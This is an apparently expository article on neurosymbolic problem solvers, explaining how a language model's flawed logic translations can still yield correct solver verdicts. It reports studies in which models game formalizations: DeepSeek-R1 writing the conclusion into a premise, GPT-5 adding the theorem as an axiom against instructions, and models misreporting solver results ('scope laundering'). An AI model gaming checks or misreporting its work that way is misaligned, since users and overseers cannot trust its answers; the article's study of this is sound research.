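# Right answers from wrong formalizations in neurosymbolic problem solvers

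## Solving a problem by translating it into logic

A neurosymbolic problem solver combines a language model with a solver, a program that derives results from formal statements by fixed rules, such as a theorem prover, planner or optimizer. In the most common design, the translate-then-solve pipeline, the language model translates the problem from ordinary prose into a formal language such as first-order logic, the solver works out what follows, and the system reports the result as its answer. *CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) applies this design to contracts, legal rules, medical calculations and formal mathematics, where a user may need to inspect the steps behind an answer.

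The rewritten problem, called the formalization, is the weak point of the design. A solver seldom makes a mistake in reasoning, but the formalization may state a different problem from the one in the text. This can produce a wrong answer, but correct deductions from a misstated problem can also lead to the right one, in which case the formalization is called spurious. A benchmark that scores only final answers counts a spurious formalization as correct.

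### Premises, query and verdict

A logic problem has premises, which are assumed to be true, and a query, which is a statement whose truth is in question. *FOLIO* (2022), a widely used dataset of such problems, contains 487 short stories with 1,435 queries and pairs the English sentences with first-order logic formulas. The task is to label each query True, False or Unknown, which most later work calls Uncertain.

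The labels are defined by entailment. Premises entail a statement if no possible situation makes all the premises true and the statement false. A query is True if the premises entail it, False if they entail its negation, and Uncertain if they entail neither. *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026), a benchmark built around a less common formal language, treats Uncertain as a necessary part of the task because it distinguishes queries the premises contradict from queries they leave open. Some datasets omit Uncertain and adopt a closed-world assumption, which counts anything the premises don't support as false. *Intermediate Languages Matter* (Beiser, Penz and Musliu, 2025) points out that a random guess is then right half the time, compared with a third of the time with three labels.

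Solvers usually test entailment by checking satisfiability. A set of statements is satisfiable if some situation makes all of them true. Premises entail a statement exactly when the premises plus the negation of that statement are unsatisfiable, so a program that can detect contradictions can also detect entailments. *Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also requires the premises to be satisfiable on their own. Without this condition, any query would pass when the premises are contradictory, because contradictory premises entail every statement.

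### A penguin called Pip

One example problem has three premises: all penguins are birds, no penguin can fly, and Pip is a penguin. The question is whether Pip can fly. The gold label, the answer a dataset would record as correct, is False.

Let P(x) mean "x is a penguin", B(x) "x is a bird" and F(x) "x can fly". The sign ∀x means "for every x", the arrow means "if … then", and ¬ means "not".

- A1: ∀x (P(x) → B(x))
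- A2: ∀x (P(x) → ¬F(x))
- A3: P(pip)
- Query: F(pip)

In A2, the English sentence begins with "no" and the formula begins with "every", but they mean the same thing. "No penguin can fly" says of everything that, if it is a penguin, it cannot fly. *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) shows its language models the same pattern in the prompt's worked examples, where "No good things are bad" becomes "for all x, if x is good then x is not bad".

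The solver now makes up to two proof attempts. In *Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026), it first tries to prove the query and returns True if it succeeds. Otherwise, it tries to prove the query's negation and returns False if it succeeds. If both attempts fail, it returns Uncertain. The prover is Prover9, a program for first-order logic that many of these pipelines use. Prover9 "always works by refutation" (Prover9 Manual, *Goals and Denials*, 2009), which means it negates the goal, adds the negation to the premises, and searches for a contradiction.

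In the first attempt the goal is F(pip), so the prover adds ¬F(pip) to A1, A2 and A3. It can derive B(pip) from A1 and A3, and ¬F(pip), which is already on the list, from A2 and A3. It can derive nothing further, and no two statements on the list contradict each other. The attempt fails, as it should, because everything on the list is true in a world whose only inhabitant is Pip, who is a penguin and a bird and cannot fly.

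In the second attempt, the goal is ¬F(pip), so the prover adds F(pip). A2 and A3 again imply ¬F(pip), which this time contradicts the added statement. The premises therefore entail ¬F(pip), and the pipeline reports False. The proof does not use A1.

Other tools reach the same verdict in slightly different ways. In Lean, a proof assistant whose small core program, the kernel, checks every step, the language model can write the proof itself. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, give their models a problem much like Pip's: the cat is blue, whoever is blue is not red, is the cat red? The proof is a single expression that applies the rule to the cat and to the fact that the cat is blue. The proof for Pip would be "A2 pip A3". Z3, a solver that handles arithmetic and data structures as well as logic, checks satisfiability directly, and Ganguly and colleagues get the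 verdict from two such checks. Given that A1 to A3 are satisfiable, the results for three questions about Pip are as follows, where S(x) means "x can swim".

| Statement | Premises plus the statement | Premises plus its negation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| B(pip): Pip is a bird | satisfiable | unsatisfiable | True |
| F(pip): Pip can fly | unsatisfiable | satisfiable | False |
| S(pip): Pip can swim | satisfiable | satisfiable | Uncertain |

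Everyone knows that penguins swim, but the premises are silent on it, so Uncertain is the correct label.

True and False each rest on a proof, but with a prover like Prover9, Uncertain may mean only that the prover found no proof. In Pip's case, the search ran out of things to derive, which shows that no proof exists. In harder problems the search can go on forever, because no procedure can decide for every set of first-order formulas whether a proof exists. Canoğlu and Qara therefore run Prover9 with a fixed time limit. Ganguly and colleagues use one status for claims that Z3 has found to be possible but not necessarily true, and another for timeouts and error messages.

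### Logic-LM, LINC and SatLM

Three systems from 2023 established the pattern. All three responded to a weakness in chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The method does not ensure that the answer follows from the written steps, even when those steps look sensible. Symbolic solvers always follow their rules, but for decades people had to write the formal input by hand. By then, language models had become good enough at writing code to take over that job.

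*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) divides the work into formulating the problem, reasoning symbolically and interpreting the result. It matches the formal language to the problem, using if-then rules for simple deduction, first-order logic for FOLIO, and constraints for ordering puzzles and law-school admission questions. Interpretation is trivial for Pip, where a proof of the negation becomes "False". For an ordering puzzle, the solver returns output such as "convertible 1, tractor 2, minivan 3", which a further step must turn into "the convertible is the oldest". If the solver rejects a formalization with an error message, the language model uses the message to try again.

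*SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) divides problem solving into parsing, planning and executing. In earlier systems, the model wrote a Python program, so it no longer had to execute the steps but still had to plan them. In SatLM, the model writes only the constraints. Given x + y = 3 and x − y = 1, with x − 2 as the quantity to find, the solver Z3 computes that x is 2 and y is 1, so the answer is 0. SatLM did better where planning was hard. It scored 69.4% on arithmetic problems that call for systems of equations, against 43.4% for the program-writing approach, but the two scored about the same on the general set of school arithmetic problems from which these came.

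Olausson and colleagues used the language model to translate sentences into logical formulas (semantic parsing) and had Prover9 do all of the deduction. They sampled ten translations of each problem and took a majority vote over the resulting verdicts. With GPT-4, the system scored 98.3% on ProofWriter, a dataset of short machine-generated sentences. On FOLIO, which experts wrote in more natural English, it scored 72.5% against 75.3% for chain-of-thought, a difference well within chance. The solver was equally reliable on both datasets, so the most likely reason for the contrast is that FOLIO is harder to translate. Canoğlu and Qara found the same contrast in five recent models, with whole-problem translation averaging 97.2% on ProofWriter against 87.0% for chain-of-thought, but 77.5% on FOLIO against 80.9%.

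The 2023 papers each guarantee the solver's part of the work, but on a condition that is easy to forget. Pan and colleagues call the reasoning "guaranteed to be faithful as long as the problem formulation is correct". Ye and colleagues say the answer is correct "with respect to the parsed specification", and Olausson and colleagues say the deductions are correct with respect to the meaning of the intermediate formulas.

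The meaning of "faithful" has also shifted since then. In *Logic-LM* it describes reasoning whose conclusion follows from the written steps. Kim and colleagues apply it to the translation, calling a formalization faithful if its axioms preserve the meaning of the natural-language premises. The query can be mistranslated too, so a working definition should cover both. A formalization is faithful if its premises and query mean the same as the premises and question in the text. How closely the meanings must match is disputed, for instance when the text leaves background knowledge unstated, but A1 to A3 are uncontroversial for Pip.

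### Running, valid, faithful, right

Four properties of a pipeline's output are easy to confuse. The formalization *runs* if the solver accepts it and returns a result. The derivation is *valid* if every step follows by the rules of the logic. The formalization is *faithful* if it preserves the meaning of the text. The answer is *right* if it matches the gold label.

Whether a formalization runs depends on its grammar. An unbalanced parenthesis stops it from running, and so does a symbol that takes one argument in one formula and two in another. The execution rate, the share of formalizations that run, used to be a serious bottleneck. Pan and colleagues report 79.9% for GPT-4 on FOLIO and 32.6% on the law-school questions. In the experiments of Kim and colleagues, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 wrote Lean code that compiled 87 to 99% of the time when they produced formalization and proof in one pass.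 But a grammatical formula can still have the wrong meaning. Without the "¬" in A2, the formalization of Pip's problem still runs, and the solver gives a valid proof that Pip can fly.

Pan and colleagues let the model use error messages to repair its formalizations. With GPT-3.5 on FOLIO, repair raised the execution rate from 66.7% to 84.3%, but accuracy among the formalizations that ran rose only from 61.8% to 64.3%. With GPT-4, the execution rate rose by about six points and accuracy among those that ran fell by half a point. They are surely right that error messages help the model turn ill-formed formulas into well-formed ones, which can still be incorrect.

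The solver guarantees only that the derivation is valid. It receives the formulas but not the text, so it cannot check one against the other. Suppose that P means "is a prime number", B "is greater than one" and F "is divisible by six", and that "pip" is a name for the number seven. A1, A2 and A3 are then true statements of arithmetic, the query becomes whether seven is divisible by six, and Prover9 reaches the same verdict by the same steps as it does when the formulas are about penguins. Li and colleagues conclude that a valid derivation from a premise that misrepresents its source is as convincing as a fluent but invented chain of reasoning.

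If the formalization is faithful and the solver finds a proof, the text entails the verdict, and the answer matches the gold label unless the label is mistaken, as labels sometimes are. Olausson and colleagues ran the expert-written formulas for FOLIO's 204 validation problems and found 8 where the result disagreed with the recorded label, so either the formulas or the label had to be wrong.

A correct answer does not show that the formalization is correct. With only three possible labels, a formalization that has little to do with the text will sometimes produce the right one. The standard scores do not detect these cases. Beiser and colleagues define answer accuracy, the share of problems with the right final answer, as the execution rate multiplied by the accuracy among the formalizations that run, and neither factor involves comparing the formulas with the text.

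Even the founding papers conflate faithfulness with getting the right answer. Olausson and colleagues ask for formulas that are "semantically valid, such that their evaluation results in the correct conclusion". Pan and colleagues measure semantic correctness by how often the formalizations that run give the right answer. By either standard, a formalization that misstates the facts about penguins but still returns the correct answer, False, for Pip counts as semantically correct.

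## How a wrong translation can give the right answer

The table lists five faulty formalizations of the Pip problem. Each one runs and lets the solver reach False, the gold label. Premises shown only as A1, A2 or A3 are the same as in the faithful version.

| Label | What is wrong | Premises | Query |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | A1 runs backwards | ∀x (B(x) → P(x)); A2; A3 | F(pip) |
| E2 | A2 has lost its condition | A1; ∀x ¬F(x); A3 | F(pip) |
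| E3 | The conclusion stands in for A2 | A1; ¬F(pip); A3 | F(pip) |
| E4 | There is an extra premise, "all birds fly" | A1; A2; A3; ∀x (B(x) → F(x)) | F(pip) |
| E5 | A2 and the query both have the wrong sign | A1; ∀x (P(x) → F(x)); A3 | ¬F(pip) |

### A reversed rule and a lost condition

In E1 the first premise means "all birds are penguins", which is false and appears nowhere in the text. The verdict stays the same because the proof that Pip cannot fly needs only A2 and A3, so inspecting the proof doesn't reveal the mistake. Only a different question does, such as "Is Pip a bird?", which should get True but gets Uncertain in E1.

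Longer problems leave more room for errors of this kind. The problems that Olausson and colleagues used had an average of 5.3 premises in FOLIO and 18.8 in ProofWriter, and many of these aren't needed for the proof. They count it as an advantage that irrelevant premises don't affect the solver, but this also holds when those premises are wrong. As an invented example, if a model has a 3% chance of mistranslating each premise, independently of the others, and the proof uses 4 of 19 premises, then 44% of formalizations will contain at least one wrong premise. In about three-quarters of those, the four premises used in the proof will all be correct.

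E2 means that nothing flies, which implies that Pip doesn't. The solver can prove this from E2 alone, without the premise that Pip is a penguin, so a person who reads the proof has a fair chance of noticing that E2 is wrong.

E2 still gives the right answer because it is stronger than the premise it replaces. If nothing flies, then no penguin flies. First-order logic is monotonic, so extra premises can add consequences but never remove any.

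- If the written premises entail the faithful ones, and do not contradict each other, every query whose correct verdict is True or False keeps that verdict.
- If the faithful premises entail the written ones, so that the translation has only lost information, every query whose correct verdict is Uncertain stays Uncertain.

The correct answer to whether Pip can swim is Uncertain. By the rule about lost information, deleting A1, A2 and A3 one after another leaves the solver's answer correct at every step, even when no premises are left.

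One of the GPT-4 translations that Pan and colleagues print as an illustration contains a mistake much like E2. In the text, Karen downloads a Netflix show if and only if she binge-watches it. In GPT-4's formula, Karen downloads something if and only if it is a Netflix show and she binge-watches it. The whole rule should apply only to Netflix shows. Because it doesn't, the formula also implies that Karen downloads nothing but Netflix shows. The question is whether *Black Mirror* is popular, given that it is a Netflix show, that Karen doesn't download it and that she binge-watches every popular Netflix show. The answer is False with either version of the rule.

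### A conclusion among the premises

E3 contains the conclusion, ¬F(pip), instead of the rule about penguins. The solver adds F(pip), immediately finds the contradiction and returns False. The proof is circular because it assumes that Pip cannot fly.

It matters that the model left out A2. If it had kept A2 and only added ¬F(pip), the new premises would have been equivalent to the old ones, because A1 to A3 already entail ¬F(pip). One could still object to where the extra premise came from, but not to the combined meaning of the premises.

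Li and colleagues describe the same move in cases where the conclusion is wrong. The model writes an unsupported conclusion into the premises, and the solver then derives it from them. They propose blocking this by restricting the model's vocabulary. The rules are fixed in advance, and the model may supply only facts whose predicates never appear as the conclusion of a rule. In the Pip problem, the model could state that Pip is a penguin, because no rule concludes that anything is a penguin. It could not state that Pip is a bird or that Pip cannot fly, so those conclusions would have to come from applying a rule. The restriction blocks the move whatever the model writes, but it does not prevent errors in the rules themselves, such as E1 and E2. Facts in the permitted vocabulary can also be false, so they still need to be checked against the text.

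Models also invent premises that stop short of stating the conclusion. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) had five language models formalize clauses from real non-disclosure agreements. One clause obliged each party to return materials on request, and the question was whether the recipient may keep some confidential information afterwards. The formalization added several axioms that had no basis in the clause, including permissions and obligations that survive the agreement. Some additions were to be expected, because the prompt told the models to write out background assumptions as formulas, but the solver treats an invented assumption exactly like a sentence of the contract.

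### A contradiction and a double error

The extra premise in E4, "all birds fly", is the sort of common knowledge a model might add. Pip is a bird by A1 and A3, so the extra premise implies that Pip flies, but A2 and A3 imply that Pip does not fly. The premises contradict each other, so every statement follows from them, and a proof from such premises is called a vacuous proof.

The verdict now depends on which proof the pipeline attempts first. In Canoğlu and Qara's procedure, the solver starts with the query, so it proves F(pip) and wrongly returns True. A pipeline that starts with the negated query proves ¬F(pip) and correctly returns False, though it would also return False for "Pip can swim". The prover may even find the ordinary proof from A2 and A3 without using the extra premise, and that proof would look just like the faithful one. A pipeline that first tests whether the premises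 are satisfiable would reject E4 regardless of proof order, and Wang and colleagues discard contradictory formalizations as invalid for this reason.

A satisfiability test can still miss a contradiction within a single premise. *Entailment-Preserving First-order Logic Representations in Natural Language Entailment* (2025) gives an abstract example, which in the Pip problem would be "anything that flies both is and is not a bird". That premise is satisfiable as long as nothing flies, so it amounts to E2. To exclude such cases, the paper accepts a proof only if it uses every premise and the query introduces no new predicates or names. This condition is so strict that the faithful formalization of the Pip problem would fail it, because the proof doesn't use A1.

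Some contradictions come from the original problem rather than the translation. Kim and colleagues found seven FOLIO problems whose English premises are contradictory. In one story, James works in the lab according to one sentence and does not work there according to the next. A faithful formalization of that story is also contradictory, so the solver can prove either answer from it.

In E5, the second premise means "all penguins can fly" and the query means "Pip cannot fly". The solver fails to prove the query, proves its negation, F(pip), and reports False. The person who asked the original question correctly takes False to mean that Pip cannot fly.

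The errors cancel because together they amount to using F to mean "cannot fly", and under that reading E5 is a faithful formalization. E5 is wrong only because of the model's description of F, which the solver never uses. The errors stop cancelling when the model translates another premise about flying with the correct sign. Suppose the text adds that Rio can fly, the model correctly writes F(rio), and the question is whether Rio is a penguin. The text entails that Rio is not a penguin, but with E5 the solver returns Uncertain.

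### Four kinds of mistake

Kim and colleagues sort the errors in formalizations into four categories.

| Category | What it covers | Pip examples |
|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | Wrong connective, negation, quantifier, direction, scope, predicate, name or order of arguments | E1 (direction), E5 (negation, twice) |
| Fabrication | A premise with no basis in the text, including the conclusion itself | E3, E4 |
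| Omission | A missing premise, or a rule without its condition | E2; also E3, which lacks A2 |
| Contradiction | Premises that cannot all be true | E4 |

The list of mistranslations comes from earlier work on single sentences, including a study of 604,000 faulty translations by students. Kim and colleagues added the other three categories because their models have to write a whole set of premises from scratch. The old kinds of error still occur in their experiments, where a model translated "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" with "there is an x" in one run and "for every x" in another.

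The categories describe the mistake, not its effect on the answer. Kim and colleagues use a separate term, formalization gaming, for errors that make a proof possible when a faithful formalization would not. The term is defined only by the outcome and implies nothing about the model's intentions. None of E1 to E5 would count as gaming, because A1 to A3 prove the same conclusion on their own. A spurious formalization therefore does not always let the system prove something that a faithful one could not.

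### Case 177

In one FOLIO problem, Case 177 in the study by Kim and colleagues, a model takes the route of E3 to a proof that the literal premises don't provide. A premise reads "The United States won the most medals in Tokyo", and the question is whether it won the most medals in the last summer Olympic games. The gold label is True. To prove this, a solver needs a rule that whoever won the most medals in the place where an event was held won the most medals at that event. The text doesn't state this rule.

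In the first stage of the experiment, the model wrote the premises and the theorem in Lean. In the second, it had to prove the theorem without altering either. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as "the United States won the most medals at the last Olympics", which is word for word the theorem. It wrote in its reasoning trace that this reading "would make the theorem trivial", but chose it anyway. The proof repeated the premise, Lean accepted it, and DeepSeek-R1 reported True. The language model that Kim and colleagues used to judge faithfulness did not flag the problem.

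GPT-5 treated the place and the event as separate, so it had no way to connect them and could not prove the theorem. In the second stage, it broke its instructions by adding the theorem itself as an axiom. Lean accepted this proof too, but GPT-5 acknowledged that the axiom was illegitimate and answered Uncertain, which the benchmark marks as wrong.

The problem tests only the step from "in Tokyo" to "at the Tokyo games", and DeepSeek-R1's formalization assumes that step. Its reading has some merit, since most people would take the phrase that way in a text about the Olympics, and a human translator might have merged the two as well. On answer accuracy, DeepSeek-R1 gets the point and GPT-5 doesn't, although only GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully.

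### Answers that do not come from the formalization

Some right answers do not come from the solver. When a formalization will not run, the Logic-LM system of Pan and colleagues uses chain-of-thought prompting instead. With GPT-4, and before any repairs, formalizations ran for 163 of the 204 FOLIO problems and gave 131 right answers, according to counts calculated from the paper's percentages. The system's total was 161, so the other 30, or 19% of its right answers, came from chain-of-thought. By the same calculation, chain-of-thought produced 54 of the system's 99 right answers on the law-school questions.

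These cases are easy to report separately. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) gives the accuracy among formalizations that run as a separate figure, which it describes as the usual practice. This figure is supposed to isolate failures of meaning. It excludes the fallback answers, but E1, E2, E3 and E5 all run and give the right answer, as does E4 in a pipeline that starts with the negated query, so they all count as correct.

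Even when the solver returns a verdict, a language model often writes the answer the user reads. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, divide the process into formalizing the question, deciding it and narrating the result. If A2 is missing its "¬", the solver proves that Pip can fly. If the model narrating the result then relies on its training on penguins instead of the proof, it will correctly tell the user that Pip cannot fly, even though the formalization is wrong.

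How often a model reverses the solver's verdict depends heavily on the set-up. Huang and Deng gave five openly available models a verdict that they had already checked and asked for the conclusion. With neutral prompts, four models always reported it correctly, and Llama-3.1-8B reversed it in 4 of 240 cases. Reversals became far more common when the input also contained misleading text. Huang and Deng propose replacing the model in this step with a fixed rule that turns the verdict into the answer, which is sensible wherever the answer depends only on the verdict. The rule cannot help with translation errors. Huang and Deng define a faithful formalization as one on which the solver reaches the same verdict as on the intended formula, and all five faulty formalizations meet that definition for the yes-or-no question about Pip.

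The gap is much wider when the model never receives the solver's verdict. Wang and colleagues told models to formalize a contract clause and classify the hypothesis by running the solver. They then ran the solver, Z3, on the models' formalizations and compared the results. Models often reported an entailment or a contradiction as the solver's result when Z3 returned Neutral, the equivalent of Uncertain. They call this scope laundering. Its rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B, though Qwen's figure drops to 28.6% without the invalid cases.

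For all five models, the reported classifications were more accurate than the solver's. Part of the difference comes from programs that never ran, which count as errors for the solver. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no such failures, but its reported answers were still right 83.0% of the time, compared with 74.5% for Z3 on the same formalizations. So in at least 8.5% of the problems, and at least one in ten of those Claude got right, its formalization led to a wrong verdict but its answer was right. Someone who saw only the higher score would overestimate how well formal reasoning had worked.

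A model's final answer can also differ from the conclusion of its own reasoning. In Case 41, another FOLIO problem that Kim and colleagues examined, DeepSeek-R1 mistranslated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores. Its reasoning led to Uncertain, but it answered True, and the gold label was False. The answer was still wrong, but in another problem such a mismatch might produce the right one.

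### How many right answers are spurious

Leave fallbacks and misreported verdicts aside, and suppose that the solver's verdict is always the final answer. Let f be the share of formalizations that are faithful, and let g be the probability that an unfaithful one gives the right answer. Assume also that a faithful formalization always gives the right answer. Then:

accuracy = f + (1 − f)g

spurious share of right answers = (1 − f)g / (f + (1 − f)g)

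If f = 0.70 and g = 0.40, then 70 of 100 formalizations are faithful, and all 70 give right answers. Of the 30 unfaithful ones, 12 give right answers and 18 give wrong ones. Accuracy is 82%, and 12 of the 82 right answers, about 15%, are spurious.

A benchmark reports the 82% and nothing else, and the same score fits very different values of f.

| g | Faithful share f if accuracy is 82% | Spurious share of right answers |
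|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 0% |
| 0.20 | 78% | 5% |
| 0.40 | 70% | 15% |
| 0.60 | 55% | 33% |

The number of spurious right answers can also be estimated from the number of wrong answers, which are easy to count. If a fraction g of unfaithful formalizations give the right answer, there are g/(1 − g) spurious right answers for every wrong one, so with g = 0.40 three wrong answers imply about two spurious right ones. Pan and colleagues report that 80.4% of the GPT-4 formalizations that ran on FOLIO gave the right answer. If g were one in three, only about 71% of those that ran would have been faithful.

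The assumption that a faithful formalization always gives the right answer is too generous. In runs where the model wrote formalization and proof together, Kim and colleagues' judge classed 77% of the wrong True and False answers as resting on faithful formalizations. The judge makes mistakes, but the figure would be zero if the assumption held. One cause is questionable labels in the dataset. A FOLIO story puts Beijing in northern China, and the label for "Beijing is in southern China" is Uncertain, though Kim and colleagues think it should be False. Another cause is unstated knowledge. Olausson and colleagues give the example of a rule that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, followed by the statement that Harry read *Walden*. A literal translation does not include the fact that Harry is a person, so the solver cannot conclude that he gained knowledge.

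If faithful formalizations give the right answer with probability h, accuracy becomes fh + (1 − f)g. With h = 0.95 and the other numbers as before, accuracy falls from 82% to 78.5%, and the spurious share rises only from 14.6% to 15.3%. The correction matters more when estimating the share of faithful formalizations from accuracy. An accuracy of 82% would then imply that 76% of formalizations are faithful, rather than 70%.

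g depends mainly on how many answers are possible and how many errors are harmless. With FOLIO's three labels, a guess is right about a third of the time, and harmless errors such as E1 raise g further. If a share u of unfaithful formalizations have only harmless errors and the rest do no better than chance, then g = u + (1 − u)/3, which reaches 0.40 when u is only one in ten. The invented numbers used for E1 above would put g over 0.80. Other errors lower g, because a single wrong sign in a premise that the proof needs can turn False into True, which is worse than chance.

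Lost information makes g differ between labels. Olausson and colleagues found that their system answered Uncertain on 57% of FOLIO problems, against 41% for chain-of-thought with the same model, and they attribute this to translations that drop part of the text. In one case, a single predicate, "NaziGermanPolitician", stood for everything the text said about Heinrich Schmidt, so the solver could not derive that Schmidt was German. Such a loss can make the answer wrong when the gold label is True or False, but not when it is Uncertain. A correct Uncertain is therefore weaker evidence of a good translation than a correct True or False.

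When there are many possible answers, a wrong formalization rarely gives the right one by luck. The law-school questions have five options, so chance alone gives the right answer one time in five. If the answer is a number, a wrong equation will seldom have that number as its solution, and with g = 0.02 and f = 0.70, fewer than 1% of right answers would be spurious. But E1 and E3 don't depend on luck. The answer is still right if a misstated condition has no bearing on the result, or if the formalization already has the answer written into it. Non-binding constraints and hard-coded solutions therefore remain a problem in optimization, even though the possible answers are practically unlimited.

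## What a formalization has to preserve

Two auditors can read the same formalizations, agree about every formula, and still report very different error rates. In the earlier invented example with 19 premises, about 44% of the formalizations contain a wrong premise, but only about 11% contain one that the proof uses. An auditor therefore has to choose a standard before counting errors, and there are at least five candidates.

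- Answer standard: over many problems, the system's answers match the gold labels. Nothing else matters.
- Relevance standard: the query and every premise that bears on it mean what they mean in the text. The model may drop the rest.
- Equivalence standard: the formalization is logically equivalent to an accepted reading of the text.
- Counterpart standard: each phrase of the text has a counterpart in the formulas, and each part of the formulas has one in the text.
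- Support standard: the formalization assumes nothing that the text does not support.

Two of these need more precise wording. A premise bears on the question if it belongs to some set of premises that proves the query or its negation, and the set would no longer do so without it. The text supports a premise if the text entails it. Under these definitions, with F read as "can fly", the five faulty formalizations of the Pip problem fare as follows.

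| Standard | E1: reversed rule | E2: lost condition | E3: conclusion replaces rule | E4: extra premise | E5: two wrong signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | passes | passes | passes | depends on proof order | passes |
| Relevance | passes | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Equivalence | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Counterpart | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Support | fails | fails | passes | fails | fails |

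The answer standard accepts almost everything, but the other standards differ on E1 and E3. E1 contains a false premise that the proof doesn't use. Everything in E3 follows from the text, but the language model drew the conclusion that the solver was supposed to draw.

### Many problems or many questions

Users want answers, and anyone with a list of gold labels can check them easily. A solver may get one problem right by luck, but luck won't keep producing right answers over a thousand problems.

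E3 does not depend on luck. If a language model solves every problem informally and then writes its answer into the premises, the pipeline will be right exactly as often as the model's informal reasoning is, and testing it on more problems of the same kind will never reveal that the model is doing this.

Asking more questions about the same formalization exposes errors that a single right answer can hide. Philosophers of logic have developed a version of this idea. *Criteria for logical formalization* (Peregrin and Svoboda, 2013) argues that a formula should be tested by the inferences it licenses, not by its truth conditions. *Holistic Inferential Criteria of Adequate Formalization* (Reinmuth, 2020) discusses their two principles. Under the principle of reliability, a formula is an adequate translation of a sentence only if the arguments it makes formally valid are also correct in ordinary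 language. Under the principle of ambitiousness, a translation is better when it makes a larger number of correct arguments formally valid.

The principles reveal errors that the question about flying does not. E1's formula for "all penguins are birds" violates reliability because it makes the argument "all penguins are birds, Rio is a bird, so Rio is a penguin" formally valid. E1 also does badly on ambitiousness, because the correct argument "all penguins are birds, Pip is a penguin, so Pip is a bird" is no longer valid. E2 violates reliability because it makes "no penguin can fly, so no parrot can fly" valid. It also loses the correct argument "no bird can fly, all penguins are birds, so no penguin can fly", because its formula for the conclusion means that nothing can fly. E3 passed the support standard but violates reliability too. It makes "no penguin can fly, so Pip cannot fly" valid,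 and that argument is incorrect without the premise that Pip is a penguin. The support standard compares ¬F(pip) with the whole text, whereas reliability compares it only with the sentence it replaces.

E4 slips past, since the extra premise translates no sentence and the principles apply only to pairs of a sentence and a formula.

E5 is harder to handle because the principles test one formula at a time and presuppose that the other translations are correct. If the model wrote "can fly" as ¬F everywhere, every argument about flying would still get the right verdict. Reinmuth notes that Peregrin and Svoboda don't count the key, which assigns English expressions to symbols, as part of the formalization. Brun (2023), in *Logical Forms*, does count it. His example is "Joe loves beer, but Mary does not", formalized as "p and not q". The formula is right if p stands for "Joe loves beer" and wrong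 if p stands for "Mary loves beer", but nobody can tell which it is without the key. On Brun's view, E5 is plainly incorrect. An auditor should side with Brun, because people who inspect a formalization rely on the model's descriptions of its predicates.

The number of arguments one could test is also unlimited. Peregrin and Svoboda therefore settle for a sample, reasoning that the judgement becomes more reliable as the sample gets larger and more varied. Benchmarks provide very small samples; FOLIO, for example, has about three queries per story.

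### Equivalence, and why 1 = 1 passes

If a formalization and the faithful version gave the same verdict on every query in their shared vocabulary, they would be logically equivalent. Each premise of one version is itself a query whose verdict is True under that version, so the other version must entail it, and vice versa. When applied to every possible query about a single text, the answer standard is therefore the same as the equivalence standard. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) starts from much the same idea in formal mathematics, that what a statement implies and what implies it together determine its meaning.

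Equivalence is attractive because it constrains what a formalization means but not how it is written. For example, A2 could also read "there is no x such that x is a penguin and x can fly". Brun similarly requires that the formula, read with its key, be true in the same situations as the sentence.

Whether two statements are equivalent depends on what one may assume. Carl (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for (De-)Formalization and Natural Argumentation Exercises*, faced this problem while building software to mark students' translations. If two statements count as equivalent whenever accepted mathematics proves that each implies the other, then all theorems are equivalent, because mathematics proves all of them. A student could then formalize any theorem as 1 = 1. Similarly, in the penguin example, anyone who may assume a zoology textbook can prove both A1 and A2, so either formula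 could stand in for the other.

Carl's remedy is to allow no background theory, so that the equivalence has to be a truth of logic. This separates A1 from A2, since A1 is true and A2 is false in a world where penguins are birds and can fly. He limits the remedy to sentences that are neither tautologies nor contradictions. All contradictory sets of premises are logically equivalent, so without this limit any contradiction, whatever its subject, would count as an equivalent formalization of the FOLIO story in which James both works and doesn't work in the lab.

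Mohammad and Sheikh keep the background theory, defining faithfulness as provable equivalence in Lean together with its mathematical library. Under this definition, 1 = 1 counts as a faithful formalization of any theorem that follows from the library. Their test is less likely to accept such a formalization, because it gives the prover only 30 seconds per query, which is too short to prove most theorems.

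Even a formalization with the right truth conditions can build the conclusion into the premises. Brun's example is the inference "Alf is a bachelor, hence Alf is not a carrot". It is valid because of what "bachelor" and "carrot" mean, which first-order logic does not encode. But "Alf is a bachelor" is true in the same situations as "Alf is a bachelor and not a carrot". If matching truth conditions were enough, one could formalize the premise as "p and not q", and the conclusion, "not q", would follow by logic alone. Brun infers that correct truth conditions are necessary but not sufficient for an adequate formalization.

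Adding ¬F(pip) to A1, A2 and A3 is the same move, and it too leaves the premises logically equivalent to the originals. This is harmless if the reader only needs to know that the text entails the verdict, but a reader who wants to see why Pip cannot fly gets a one-line proof that just restates the added premise.

### Matching phrases

The counterpart standard rules out both tricks, because no phrase in a theorem about triangles corresponds to 1 = 1 and no sentence in the penguin text corresponds to ¬F(pip). A reader with little logic can apply the standard line by line, and benchmarks that score translations phrase by phrase presuppose it.

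Language models tend to replace an odd sentence with a familiar one. Carl gave text-davinci-003, which was state of the art in early 2023, the sentence "Barking dogs don't bark", with predicates for dogs, barking and biting. The model wrote a formula about biting, as in the proverb "Barking dogs don't bite". Given "Barking cats don't bite" and no predicate for cats, it used the one for dogs. GPT-4-Turbo no longer made this kind of substitution in Carl's later trials.

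Applied strictly, though, the standard rejects good translations such as A1, which contains an "if … then" that "All penguins are birds" lacks. Brun, in *Adequate Formalization and De Morgan's Argument*, says that such surface rules would reject a great many standard formalizations unless they are interpreted liberally. Peregrin and Svoboda use grammatical similarity only to choose between formalizations that are otherwise equal. A loose version of the standard accepts bad translations. If the auditor only checks that "all", "penguins" and "birds" each have a counterpart, E1 passes, because only their order is wrong.

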